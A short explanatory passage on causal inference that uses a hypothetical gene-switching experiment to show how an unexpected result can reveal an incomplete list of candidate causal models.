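An experiment can also show that the list of candidates was incomplete. If Y were active in 65% of cells after biologists tried to switch X on in all of them, the result would match neither the 80% of world A nor the 50% of worlds B and C. To interpret it, they would need to measure X in the same cells. If X were on in only 75% of them, world A would fit, because 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%. If X were on in every cell, the likely explanation would be that X affects Y and a hidden cause or selection accounts for the rest of the correlation.
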